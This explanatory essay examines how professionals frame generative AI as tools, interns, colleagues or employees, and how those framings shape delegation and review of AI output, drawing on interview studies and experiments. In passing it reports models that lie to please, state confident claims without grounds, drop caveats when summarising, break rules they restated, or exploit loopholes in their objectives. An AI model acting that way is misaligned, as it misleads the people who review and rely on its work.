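# Intern, assistant or colleague: how professionals describe generative AI models and how they check the work

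## What is delegation to a generative model, and what is a framing?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, code or images in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have become common in offices, where accountants, lawyers, engineers and managers use them to draft memos, write software, summarise meetings and review contracts. The output nearly always reads well but is sometimes wrong, so someone has to decide how closely to check it before acting on it.

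People who work with generative models often describe them as tools, interns, junior engineers or colleagues, and some companies now speak of AI employees. Much of this is just a manner of speaking, but each comparison also implies something about what the model does well, where it will go wrong, who answers for its errors and how much of its output needs reading. If the comparison fits badly, even a conscientious person may check the wrong things.

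### Models, agents and delegation

The simplest generative model returns an answer and stops, and the person does whatever comes next. An agent is a generative model that uses software tools over many steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, until it reaches some stopping point. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of what goes wrong when people hand work to such systems, describes this as a change from answering to acting. Published definitions of "agent" differ in their details, and the OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares them feature by feature. For anyone who has to check the work, the important feature is that an agent can change things before a person has read any of its output.

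Delegation means handing a task to a model, together with some say over how to do it. Mittal and colleagues point out that people delegate in loose everyday language ("fix a piece of code"), which leaves most of the job open. The agent has to interpret the request, plan the work, select actions and report what it did. Older automated systems had far less room to decide, because they worked within a fixed set of actions and a predefined workflow. The reporting step is especially important because the reviewer's main account of the work comes from the same system that did it.

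Delegation is also becoming more common. An analysis cited by Mittal and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, found that users delegated a task in 27% of the interactions it examined from January 2025 and 39% of those from August 2025.

*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes delegation from use by timing, since the decision to delegate comes before the model is used. For example, a finance department might decide in January that a model will draft its monthly budget memos. That decision is the delegation, and the use happens each month when somebody types in the instructions. By then the department may already have settled most of what determines how well the memos are checked, such as who reads them and how much time that person has.

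Some researchers define delegation much more demandingly. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define "intelligent delegation" as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and limits, makes the intent clear and gives the parties some basis for trusting each other. This definition suits their purpose, which is to design a framework for delegating well, including from one AI agent to another, but it is less useful for describing what people do at work. Someone who types a vague request and leaves the model to work on it has delegated in the ordinary sense but has met almost none of those conditions. The definition also includes the transfer of accountability, and whether a model can receive it is much disputed.

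### Oversight, review and accountability

Oversight covers everything people do to direct, check, correct or stop delegated work, including writing clear instructions and refusing an agent permission to send email. Review is the part of oversight in which people examine output before anyone uses it. Escalation means asking someone else to check the work before approving it. Accountability is a position rather than an activity. The accountable person must answer for the result and bear its consequences, whether or not she reviewed anything.

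When a model only answers, people can provide nearly all the oversight by reviewing its output, because nothing happens until a person acts on the answer. Review isn't enough for an agent, which may already have done something that can't be undone. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how people delegate it. They contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database.

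Another feature on their list is verifiability, or how difficult and costly it is to confirm that the result is right. A mathematical proof in a formal language is at the easy end, since software can check it and nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research is at the hard end, where the person who delegates either trusts the source or pays for slow expert checking.

Most office documents are a mixture. In an invented example, a finance manager has to approve a budget memo that a generative model drafted. The memo recommends a new contract with a supplier and states in its opening paragraph that the contract will cut costs. But a table further down shows the annual cost rising by 9%, from 400,000 under the present contract to 436,000 under the new one, so the recommendation rests on a false claim.

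The manager can find this error without outside information by reading the sentence and the table together, which takes perhaps a minute. Other questions about the memo are much harder to settle, such as whether 436,000 is a realistic estimate or whether the supplier will still be in business next year. Her time is limited, and what she takes the draft to be will probably influence how she uses it.

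### What people carry over with a comparison

The standard account of how such comparisons work comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. In *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (1980), they argue that metaphor is a way of thinking in which people understand one kind of thing, usually something abstract, through another that is more concrete. Their best-known example is time as money. English speakers talk of spending, budgeting, investing and running out of time. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable, so people who think of time as money also think of it as limited and valuable. Lakoff and Johnson call these consequences the entailments of the metaphor, and they carry over from the familiar case without anyone having to state them.

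A framing also brings in other parts of the familiar case. Lakoff and Johnson note that treating ideas as people (someone's "brainchild") gives them parents, and treating them as plants gives them seeds. Likewise, a manager who calls a model an intern brings in a supervisor, a period of learning, mistakes that come from inexperience, and an employer who takes responsibility for the intern's work. If she calls it a spreadsheet, she brings in a user who typed in the figures and is solely responsible if they are wrong.

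The transfer is always partial. People also speak of ideas as food, as fashions and as cutting instruments, although these metaphors contradict one another. Lakoff and Johnson explain that people use several metaphors, each capturing a part, because no single concrete thing has the right structure to define an abstract one completely: "each metaphor hides more than it highlights". By the same reasoning, a person who calls a model a tool in the morning and a colleague in the afternoon is not necessarily confused, since she may be describing two different aspects of it.

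Lakoff and Johnson also hold that people understand a metaphor only through experience of the familiar thing, and that most such experience depends on culture. Someone who has supervised a dozen interns, someone who was recently one, and someone whose firm uses interns mainly to fetch documents will therefore expect different things of a model called an "intern", though they may all agree when a colleague uses the word.

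A framing is the role a person or an organisation uses to describe the model. Under a tool framing, the model is an instrument and its output is the user's own work. Under an intern framing, it is an eager beginner who needs instruction and whose drafts need correction; "junior engineer" and "junior associate" are variants. Under a colleague framing, it is a teammate that shares in the reasoning. An AI employee is an agent that an organisation has given a formal role, often with a name and a place on the organisational chart.

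In *The Machine Genie*, Barrett (2026) interviewed students and staff, mostly at a university writing centre, about the metaphors they use for language models. He observes that product names such as "assistant" and "co-pilot" are already metaphors. He grants that "tool" feels literal, but argues that people who think of a model as a tool, especially a particular tool, still import associations. One interviewee compared ChatGPT to a calculator and concluded that you have to know the long way of solving the equation before you take the short one. Barrett's argument seems stronger for "calculator" than for "tool" alone, since software is a tool in a fairly literal sense. But "tool" alone gives little guidance on checking, because a hammer, a calculator and a search engine need very different kinds of attention, and a user has to have one of them in mind to know what to check.

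Here is what the finance manager might expect, and check, if the same budget memo came from three familiar sources.

| Source of the draft | What she would expect | What she would check |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet | Correct arithmetic on whatever figures someone entered, and no opinion about the contract | The inputs and the formulas; she would write the summary sentence herself |
| An intern | Effort and good faith, with a patchy grasp of the business | Every line, including whether the sentence agrees with the table |
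| A trusted colleague | Someone who knows the contract and has already reconciled the text with the figures | The recommendation, and perhaps one surprising number |

The manager sets out to compare the sentence with the table only if she thinks of the model as an intern. If she thinks of it as a spreadsheet, she might still catch the error by accident when writing the summary from the figures. But the model has already written a fluent summary, so she loses that chance unless she deliberately ignores the text. If she thinks of it as a colleague, she has a sensible reason to skip the comparison, because a competent person who had looked at the table would not have written that sentence.

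### Formal and real authority

Whatever she has in mind, the manager has the right to reject the memo. If she doesn't read it closely, she keeps that right but may not control the decision. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their examples, the party with the right to decide lacks knowledge that another party has: shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

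Their model has a superior and a subordinate who choose among several projects. (Economists call the subordinate "the agent", a usage much older than AI agents.) At the outset neither knows what the projects are worth. The superior can put in effort and learn this with probability E; the subordinate learns it with probability e. If the superior learns, she picks the project she likes best and gains B. If she doesn't, and the subordinate does, she accepts his recommendation. He recommends the project *he* likes best, which on average gives her only a fraction α of B. A high α means that the two want much the same thing. With g(E) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

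E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The first term is the case in which the superior knows enough to decide for herself. The second is the case in which she approves what her subordinate has in effect decided, so the subordinate has real authority but no formal authority. In the model, a superior who has learned nothing does better to accept the proposal than to pick a project blindly, so her approval isn't negligent.

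The formula also shows how much effort she should make. Raising E slightly gains her B·(1 − e·α) per unit of added probability, and she should continue until the extra effort would outweigh that gain. The better she thinks the source is, the smaller the gain she expects, so the less she should read. In an invented example, if the subordinate is almost always informed and wants nearly what she wants (e and α both 0.9), learning for herself is worth 0.19 of B. If he is informed half the time and α is 0.6, it is worth 0.70 of B, more than three times as much.

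A framing might work by changing the manager's estimates of e and α, since she doesn't know their true values for the model that drafted her memo. If she thinks of the model as a trusted colleague, she will estimate both generously and read less. Reading less is reasonable given those estimates, but whether it is wise depends on their accuracy. Tomašev and colleagues call the match between trust and capability "trust calibration" and consider it hard to achieve with current AI models, which tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

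This is a weak point in the analogy. In Aghion and Tirole's model, some projects are bad enough that a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing. A proposal therefore reaches the superior only when the subordinate has learned about the projects, which is a large part of why rubber-stamping is safe there. A generative model may produce a confident recommendation whether or not it has the relevant information, as in the budget memo, so an approver who signs such drafts unread can do worse than one who approves nothing.

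The theory's account of motive also applies poorly to models. One of the paper's main arguments for giving up control is that a human subordinate works harder when he expects his superior to leave his choice alone. This effect has no obvious counterpart in a model drafting a memo, and the model does not recommend a project to further its career, as a human subordinate might. Training can still produce differences of aim, as Tomašev and colleagues note, when developers give a system an imperfect objective or the system exploits loopholes in its objective.

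The part about information does carry over. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to managers who approve AI-produced drafts. If the finance manager signs the memo without comparing the sentence with the table, she has exercised her formal authority, but the content of the draft has determined the outcome. Her signature shows that she had the right to stop the contract, but not that she knew enough to decide whether to stop it.

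Aghion and Tirole write that a superior is more likely to end up in this position when she has too many people or activities under her, or when the decision is urgent. They add in a footnote that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they waited for the finished document before getting involved. Generative models could make a superior's overload worse because they produce drafts quickly, while reading takes as long as before. In management research, a manager's span of control is the number of workers she can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need an equivalent figure for AI agents, the number an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

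None of this establishes that a manager who calls the model an intern reads its memo as she would read an intern's. Lakoff and Johnson argue in *Metaphors We Live By* that metaphors can shape what people perceive and do without their noticing. But the evidence in their 1980 article on the same theory consists mainly of everyday English expressions, which are good evidence of how people talk and much weaker evidence of what they do with a document. The manager might call the model an intern because everyone in her department does, and then skim the memo. She might call it a colleague and check every figure because a bad contract once cost her a bonus. Or her workload might determine how carefully she checks, whatever word she uses. Testing whether people behave as these expectations suggest requires distinguishing what they say about the model, what they say they do with its output, and what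 researchers have observed them doing.

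## Which comparisons do professionals use, and where do they come from?

The comparisons professionals use for generative models differ mainly in how much independence professionals attribute to the model. The main ones, from least to most independent, are tool, assistant or copilot, intern or junior, colleague, team of specialists, and employee. People don't keep strictly to one, and some switch within a single interview.

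Many of the recorded descriptions come from interviews by Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models. It used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals for ten to fifteen minutes each: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. The company recruited them through crowdworking platforms and warns that this may have attracted people with more experience of AI, or a better opinion of it, than most workers. The participants also knew that an AI model was interviewing them.

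### Tools, assistants and copilots

An office assistant told Anthropic's interviewer, "It's a tool to me like a computer was." She reasoned that computers had let mathematicians do more without replacing them. In her comparison, the model speeds up the work while the user still makes the judgements.

In advertising, people also use the word "tool" to limit who sees a model's output. Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people who worked for 12 creative agencies in the United States and Canada in 2024. (Joffe works at Google.) An executive creative director described AI images as "a tool amongst ourselves" and a way of showing clients a concept. The agency often used them in pitches but had never shown one to consumers. A wrong detail in such an image matters little, because someone will make the real picture later.

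The weak point of the tool comparison is that it implies the user is in charge. All 125 creative workers in Anthropic's sample wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many acknowledged moments when the software made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. A musician admitted that "the plugin has most of the control". A plugin is plainly a tool, so calling software a tool doesn't settle who makes the decisions.

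Professionals who describe the model as an assistant give it slightly more freedom. A copywriter in Clarke and Joffe's study used ChatGPT "essentially as an assistant" when a phrase came out too sophisticated or not sophisticated enough. He noticed the problem, and the model supplied alternatives. Clarke and Joffe infer that he doesn't trust the model to judge style and does that himself. The comparison suits small requests like this, where the user is already looking at the sentence and checks the answer almost automatically.

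Software companies promote this comparison through their product names. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub sell assistants under the name Copilot, and Barrett observed that such names are already metaphors. "Copilot" implies more than "assistant". On an airliner, the copilot is a licensed pilot who flies part of the time and checks the captain's work. A user who took the name literally would expect the model to catch her mistakes, although most users probably take it to mean only that they are in charge.

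### Interns and juniors

The intern comparison has a clearer history, much of which involves *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a 2023 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing. Its writer, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued that people do better to think of AI as a person than as software, even though it isn't a person. He described the models as free interns who are "weird, somewhat alien", extremely fast and inclined to lie to please their employer. He said users would have to learn their intern's strengths and weaknesses, point out its errors and ask for better work, and he suspected that this would take at least five to ten hours of real use.

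Mollick also sorted tasks into four groups. "Just me" tasks stay with the person. "Delegated" tasks are tedious and fairly unimportant, and the user reviews the results. In "centaur" tasks, person and model work closely together, and "automated" tasks run without any checking. He expected very few automated tasks for the time being, because the models made too many mistakes. Yet he said he often asked a model for programs in Python, a language he doesn't know, and used the code without checking it. Although he is the best-known advocate of the intern comparison, he called it "very loose" in a footnote.

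The comparison spread quickly. On 20 May 2023, Business Insider's *A Wharton professor says AI is like an 'intern'* (2023) repeated Mollick's remark, first reported by CBS, that this intern "lies a little bit". Microsoft passed the advice on to customers in an interview with him. By September 2024, usability specialist Jakob Nielsen's *4 Metaphors for Working with AI* (2024) called the comparison a cliché that now understated what the models could do. Nielsen had first met it in Mollick's articles of May 2023, so Mollick probably popularised it, though he may not have coined it.

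Workers often use more specific comparisons than "intern". A consumer researcher told Clarke and Joffe that she treats ChatGPT like "a really underpaid year one management consulting analyst". She has it go through comments from customer-support tickets line by line and put each one into one of five categories. She calls herself a bit of a micromanager. She knows her corrections might in theory improve the model, but she makes them only because she doesn't want incorrect information.

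A creative director in the same study compared the model to a junior writer who produces "a bunch of copy" by brute force. He picks out phrases he likes, combines them and rewrites the rest. Both he and the researcher credit the model with stamina but little judgement, but their comparisons call for different kinds of review. The researcher has to check individual lines because she needs every category to be right, while the creative director needs only a few good phrases and can discard the bad ones without working out what is wrong with them.

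It is unclear how many professionals think of the model as a junior. Dejan's *How People Use AI at Work*, a summary of Anthropic's interview transcripts, presents the "junior intern" as the most consistent theme among the general workforce, but Dejan gives no count, and Anthropic's own report contains no such comparison. Dejan quotes a software developer who treated the model as "an eager but very junior developer" and approved each step, which shows that the comparison is in use but not that it is the usual one. Dejan also claims that these professionals never trust the output blindly, but this claim is weaker than it sounds because it rests on what they told an interviewer.

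### Colleagues

When people in Anthropic's interviews spoke of a partner, they often meant something they hoped for. A special education teacher hoped that AI would become "a more collaborative partner" in planning lessons and activities. A scientist wanted "a valuable research partner" that brought something new. Of the scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, and many wanted it to suggest hypotheses. They mostly used models for literature reviews, coding and writing. In 79% of the interviews, the main obstacle to doing more was a lack of trust in the output. A gamebook writer who developed stories with a model found "only the illusion of collaboration".

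Calling the model a colleague implies that it has ideas worth hearing and enough judgement to contribute to a decision. A reader who commented under Mollick's post recommended "teammate", arguing that people may dismiss an intern's ideas but will listen to a respected teammate's. This is sensible advice for brainstorming, where considering a bad idea does little harm, but it is riskier for something like the budget memo.

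Nielsen would treat the model as a coworker in two situations. In design work, person and model take turns leading, and the person rejects ideas that won't work. The model can also take on whole assignments when occasional errors don't matter, such as sorting a million customer-support tickets. He excluded tasks where every detail had to be correct, at least for 2024 models.

His example differs from the work that the consumer researcher gave to her "year one" analyst mainly in volume. A person can check a modest spreadsheet of comments but not a million tickets, so anyone who takes on that job has to tolerate some errors or check a sample. In cases like this, the amount of work may determine how much people check, and they may choose the comparison afterwards.

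Nielsen also recommends thinking of the model as a teacher or coach. The person does the work, and the model explains the material or criticises the result. For example, a researcher who has written instructions for a usability test can ask the model how participants might misread them. These roles are hard to rank by independence because the model reviews the person's work, but the person still has to decide which criticisms to accept.

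Professionals can stop seeing the model as a colleague as they gain experience with it. For *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) ran a seven-month programme with regular meetings in which people examined their own use of language models. They planned four groups of eight, but their findings rest mainly on the first, made up of final-year Master's students at Sciences Po in Paris who were also doing internships, consulting projects or research. Many of these students began by treating the model as a fellow expert, but months later they were addressing it as a novice or as an outsider who knew nothing of their field.

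Camille, a law student in the group, compared prompting to dealing with a client who has a muddled question and needs the basics explained. "You can't really assume that you're talking to a lawyer," she said. She and others also compared the model to an intern, but had reservations because it doesn't learn. We can't generalize from eight students at an elite institution to how professionals change their minds, but following the same people for months reveals shifts that a single interview would miss.

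### Teams of specialists

Developers who connect several agents tend to describe them as a team. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), Naik, Toombs and colleagues interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with such systems. One described creating "a team of little experts", each with a personality, a role and duties. Another imagined a product manager and an engineer contributing different skills. The interviewees used the agents for tasks such as writing release notes and newsletters, examining suspicious emails and automating nurse check-ups.

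Another participant compared the agents to the plumber, electrician and carpenter who build a house, to the front and back offices of a business, and to a personal shopper who consults specialised shops. This participant supplied three of the four analogies that Naik and colleagues illustrate, so the variety partly reflects one person's inventiveness.

A team is attractive because it divides the labour. One developer explained that an agent is more likely to complete a task if somebody has broken it into smaller pieces. Some of the teams included reviewer agents, which suggests that the system checks its own work. But participants described errors that grew worse as they passed from one agent to the next, whereas workers on a real building site would probably notice a colleague's obvious mistake. Participants also described agents that got stuck in unproductive loops.

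Some of the developers preferred to think in terms of software. One wanted very small functions with "a single input and a very predictable output". This is close to a tool framing, but Naik and colleagues point out that generative agents are unlikely to be so predictable. Both comparisons therefore imply a reliability that the agents may lack, whether the competence of trained specialists or the regularity of ordinary code. All the participants and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, and the systems were prototypes or internal tools. The interviews are therefore more informative about how builders think than about people who have to rely on a finished product.

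### Employees

The best-known attempt to give agents the formal status of employees came from Lattice, a human-resources software company. In July 2024 its chief executive announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way* (Franklin, 2024) that the software would accommodate "digital workers". They would have official employee records, and 404 Media reported that they would be onboarded, trained and reviewed on their performance "just as any person would be". They would also appear on organisational charts so that human staff could see their roles, according to Fortune (2024). SHRM summarised Franklin's reasoning as being that more and more employers were using agents and that it could be time to manage them through the same systems as everyone else.

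Many people objected that Lattice seemed to equate software with staff. Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart?* (2025) quotes an executive at another AI company who thought the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees". On 12 July, three days after the announcement, Franklin added a note that Lattice would "not further pursue digital workers in the product". The following month she called the affair a "big misunderstanding", according to HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024).

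Lattice had combined a practical idea with a provocative one. A company with dozens of agents needs to know what each one does and which department uses it. A register could provide this without the performance reviews or the language of employment, which offended people most.

Other companies continued to use this language. By January 2025, according to Every, Google, Microsoft, IBM and smaller firms such as Glean and Lindy were working on "AI coworkers". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also written that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Vendors have an obvious commercial reason to talk this way, since a buyer who thinks of a product as a worker may compare its price with a salary instead of with the price of other software.

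In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes two firms that took up the idea. Synthpop automates patient intake for hospitals and aims eventually to take over all the tasks of healthcare administrators. HurumoAI, which the journalist Evan Ratliff set up partly as a joke, has no other human staff, and its two AI co-founders have names and email addresses. These uses imply that an agent can handle a whole function, whereas an intern would get one draft at a time. The framing also implies that the agent has failings of its own, as an employee would. One manager said that when their agent Kevin gets something wrong, people at work ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

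### How common are these comparisons?

The manager with the agent called Kevin spoke to Wiles and colleagues, who also surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Krass reports that 31% said AI already counts as a teammate or employee where they work, and 23% said their company lists agents on organisational or work charts. The respondents then took part in an experiment on how they review documents.

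Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, attributes the survey to Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. She writes that the practice has become more popular since Lattice's retreat. A single survey can't establish that trend, though she may well be right. The survey also covers only two professions, and one of them handles personnel records, which perhaps makes its members more likely than most to think of agents as staff. The figures don't show what the other 69% call their models. Some may say "tool" and others "intern", and many may use no comparison.

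Anthropic asked a related question in interviews about the role AI plays in people's work. It distinguishes augmentation, in which a model collaborates with the user on a task, from automation, in which the model performs the task directly. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. When Anthropic analysed actual conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation, so people seem to describe their use of AI as more collaborative than it is in practice.

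Anthropic suggests that the two samples may differ, or that people may use different products for different tasks, rework an answer after the conversation ends, or see their own use as more collaborative than it is. Also, one figure counts people and the other counts tasks. A consultant who spends most of her day discussing a report with Claude, but also has it format forty references, could truthfully call her main use collaboration and still add mostly automated tasks to the total. The comparison gives good reason to distrust self-descriptions, but it doesn't show how wrong they are.

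### How comparisons enter the prompt

Creative workers often write a role directly into their instructions, which Clarke and Joffe call "configuring a coworker". An art director in their study asks ChatGPT to be a professional pharmaceutical writer, aged 35, and supplies a document showing the required style. Another asks an image generator for architecture in the manner of Zaha Hadid, because asking for a "wavy building" gives a totally different result. The consumer researcher chooses between models in a similar way, using ChatGPT for data analysis but preferring Claude for storyboards because it sounds less "businessy".

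The role a user assigns in a prompt may have little to do with how they regard the model. The creative director who compared it to a junior writer tells it to pretend to be a 35-year-old marketing executive at the client's company, or sometimes a consumer the client wants to reach. He then gives this "fake person" feedback on the copy as he would a junior. The age and job title mainly set the tone and audience. Mollick had already warned that telling a model it is an expert won't make it one and that the user still has to judge the results.

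Giving the model a role can also save effort. The students in Alcaras and Ricci's study preferred a quick line such as "you're a social media marketing expert" to explaining fully what the task required, although a manager who briefed a new employee this way would expect poor results. One student, Tobias, also liked to tell the model that the task was very important for his work. He couldn't tell whether this improved the answers, but it made him feel he had put in enough effort.

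The participants donated more than 600 conversations, so Alcaras and Ricci could compare such accounts with what people had typed. Many of the prompts were hasty and awkward, with numerous typos, as the students acknowledged. They took more care when something went wrong, when testing the model, or when they hoped to reuse a prompt.

Alcaras and Ricci use the term "configuration work" for the effort of making a general-purpose model usable for a particular job. Part of this work is dividing the job into pieces. Alice, another law student, found that she had to go step by step through what felt like a single task, because the model otherwise tried to do everything at once. Constance, an economist, learned that too many documents made the answers worse, so she opened separate conversations with narrower questions. A supervisor might also divide up an intern's work, but the intern would usually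 learn how the pieces fit together.

Checking the output also took effort. The models made writing faster but gave the participants much more to read, and the participants found the constant vigilance exhausting. ChatGPT made this harder because it could sound convincingly like a lawyer or an economist. Many therefore chose tasks that they could check easily. Some kept to subjects they knew well, and several relied on the model for code because they could run the code to see whether it worked.

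Some professionals found checking less tiring on tasks outside their expertise, where they knew or cared less and so applied cruder standards. But this meant they scrutinised the work least where they were least able to recognise an error, such as code that runs but calculates the wrong thing.

These habits also changed how some participants saw their own role. Constance, who came to rely on the model for all her coding, felt she was "just an interface for code that's already been written".

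## Where does the comparison with an intern hold, and where does it fail?

Comparing a generative model to an intern is most useful at the start of a task, when someone has to decide what to tell the model. The comparison is less useful once the model returns a draft, because it suggests that the model will learn from corrections, struggle mainly with difficult tasks, admit when it is unsure and explain honestly how it reached its result. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt all four assumptions, though the evidence against some is stronger than against others.

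### Context, briefs and drafts

An intern with an excellent degree may still not know that the firm fell out with a supplier last year, and generative models lack the same kind of context. Willison (2025) quotes the software engineer Liz Fong-Jones, who compares a language model to a junior developer that "has read every textbook in the world" but has never worked on your code and tends to forget everything except the last hour of conversation. She suggests giving it written reminders of where to find the style guide and the documentation, like sticky notes on an intern's desk. The developer Kristian Dupont, in *The Robot is not a Junior Developer*, thinks "junior" undersells the model's skill and prefers to imagine a talented senior developer on a perpetual first day, who would still lack that context.

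A clear brief matters when whoever does the work lacks context. The programmer ezyang (2026), in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, gives the example of asking a coding agent for a simple calculator program. If the user only wants it for herself, a short script is enough and an automated test suite would be absurd, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if she plans to release it to the public. The request may be worded identically in both cases, so a newcomer, human or AI, has to be told the purpose or has to ask.

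The drafts also need correction. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the features requested, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. In the paper's own tests, on different tasks and with a newer model, about 80% of the working code was secure. The rate depends on the task and the model, but even at the higher rate, about one working program in five had a security flaw. These flaws are easier to miss than a typical beginner's mistakes because the program runs properly.

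### Learning from correction

A supervisor who corrects an intern expects to have less to correct next month. In *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Not a “Junior Developer”*, Kretz and Steinhagen (2026) argue that supervisors should not expect this of coding assistants, which improve when a company retrains them rather than through experience on the job. Kretz and Steinhagen are scientists at a German accelerator laboratory, and their article presents an argument rather than a study.

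Guo and colleagues tested the point directly with three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code). They picked tasks on which every agent had written code that worked but had a security flaw. They then showed each agent the failed security tests, without naming the flaw, and asked it to fix the code. The agents succeeded 85.7% of the time. Later, in a new conversation, each agent got another task that invited the same type of flaw, and it introduced the flaw in 26.7% of attempts. Agents that had never seen the earlier failure did so in 27.5% of attempts, so the correction made almost no difference.

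The agents did better while the original conversation continued. On a variant of the problem they had just fixed, they introduced the flaw in 13.9% of attempts instead of 36.7%, and most of this improvement remained after six unrelated tasks. But it didn't extend to a different problem with the same type of flaw. A person who learned this way might remember to validate the phone number on one form and then forget to on the next.

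All three agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6, so other models may retain more, and the experiment had only 14 sequences of tasks. It also didn't compare the agents with human juniors, and people repeat mistakes too.

Users can get around some of this by writing the lesson down. Many coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, and *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a system that turns accepted review comments into rules in such files. But the agents in Guo and colleagues' study never recorded a fix without being asked. When the researchers asked for notes, nearly half tied the lesson to details of the task just finished.

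Giving the agents a published list of 218 general security principles had no measurable effect either, but restating the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand cut the rate of flaws from 27.5% to 16.7%. Guo and colleagues then built a system that drafts such principles from an agent's own failures and keeps only those that help in fresh tests. Agents using it repeated a flaw in 11.5% of attempts. In medical coding, where agents assign standard codes to clinical notes, *LearnActCoder* (2026) reports that a structured record of past mistakes improved accuracy on one set of codes by 5.9 percentage points but made no significant difference on another.

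Agents don't always follow a rule, even when it is well written. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 19 coding tasks from real cases in which users had corrected an agent about matters such as cleaning up files or following a workflow. Across six models, the agents satisfied 31.6% of the users' preferences with no reminder and 55.0% when given the full list of rules. The figure rose to 70.1% when the rules came with explicit criteria and the system checked the work against them. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

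Suppose the finance manager from the earlier example corrects the false claim about savings in January's budget memo. She would then have some reason to read February's memo less closely if an intern had written January's, but very little if a model had. A standing instruction that every statement about cost must agree with the table will probably help, but she still has to check whether the model followed it.

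### Which tasks go wrong

Supervisors usually check the hardest parts of an intern's work most closely, and assume that an intern who can reconcile a complicated set of accounts can also copy a date. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why this reasoning fails for AI. A person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, but models can do very well on some problems and fail on others that look much the same.

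In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time an expert needs is therefore a poor guide to which of these tasks the agent will get wrong.

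It is less clear how users respond to this unevenness. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

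Average bids were 27 cents among people who had seen one error and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, as they presumably would if a human assistant had made them, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment can't show where models actually fail. It also measured whether people would use the tool at all, whereas someone reviewing a document has to decide which parts to read closely.

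The intern comparison can mislead a manager who is deciding which parts of a model's work to check closely. The manager might concentrate on a five-year cost projection and skim the opening paragraph, but the model may have done the projection correctly and misstated in the opening paragraph which of two contracts is cheaper.

### Doubt and explanations

A good intern says when a task is beyond him, but Kretz and Steinhagen write that models signal uncertainty inconsistently and that the signals don't reliably track competence. They give no measurements, although Tomašev and colleagues take a similar view of current models. Interns also hide their doubts, especially from the people who evaluate them. But they often reveal them by asking odd questions or handing in a section that is too thin, while a model's guess usually reads as smoothly as the text around it.

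A research team at the carmaker Nissan had trouble with both doubt and explanations when it used generative models in research on future cars. *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul* (St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei, 2026) describes nine months of this work, from June 2024 to March 2025. The team used the models as a mock customer, a creative partner and a junior researcher, and each role raised different concerns.

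As mock customers, the models produced dozens of plausible car journeys, including bringing home a newly adopted dog, which the researchers hadn't considered. But the invented customers were implausibly cheerful. None had a minor collision, and a travelling photographer never worried about her equipment being stolen. When the researchers asked why Charles, a simulated electrician, unloaded his tools before checking in at a site, the model's answer was that unloading first would let him assess the layout, though it would make more sense to walk around the site before unloading. A real electrician could have given a reason or admitted he hadn't thought about it.

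A model also dropped some doubts when it summarised the responses. One simulated customer said that an on-screen avatar might be worth considering *if* it could reduce stress by providing traffic updates. The summary described the avatar as a companion that can reduce stress. The team later tested the avatar with real people and heard many of the same themes, but the share who preferred each version was completely different from what the simulated customers had suggested.

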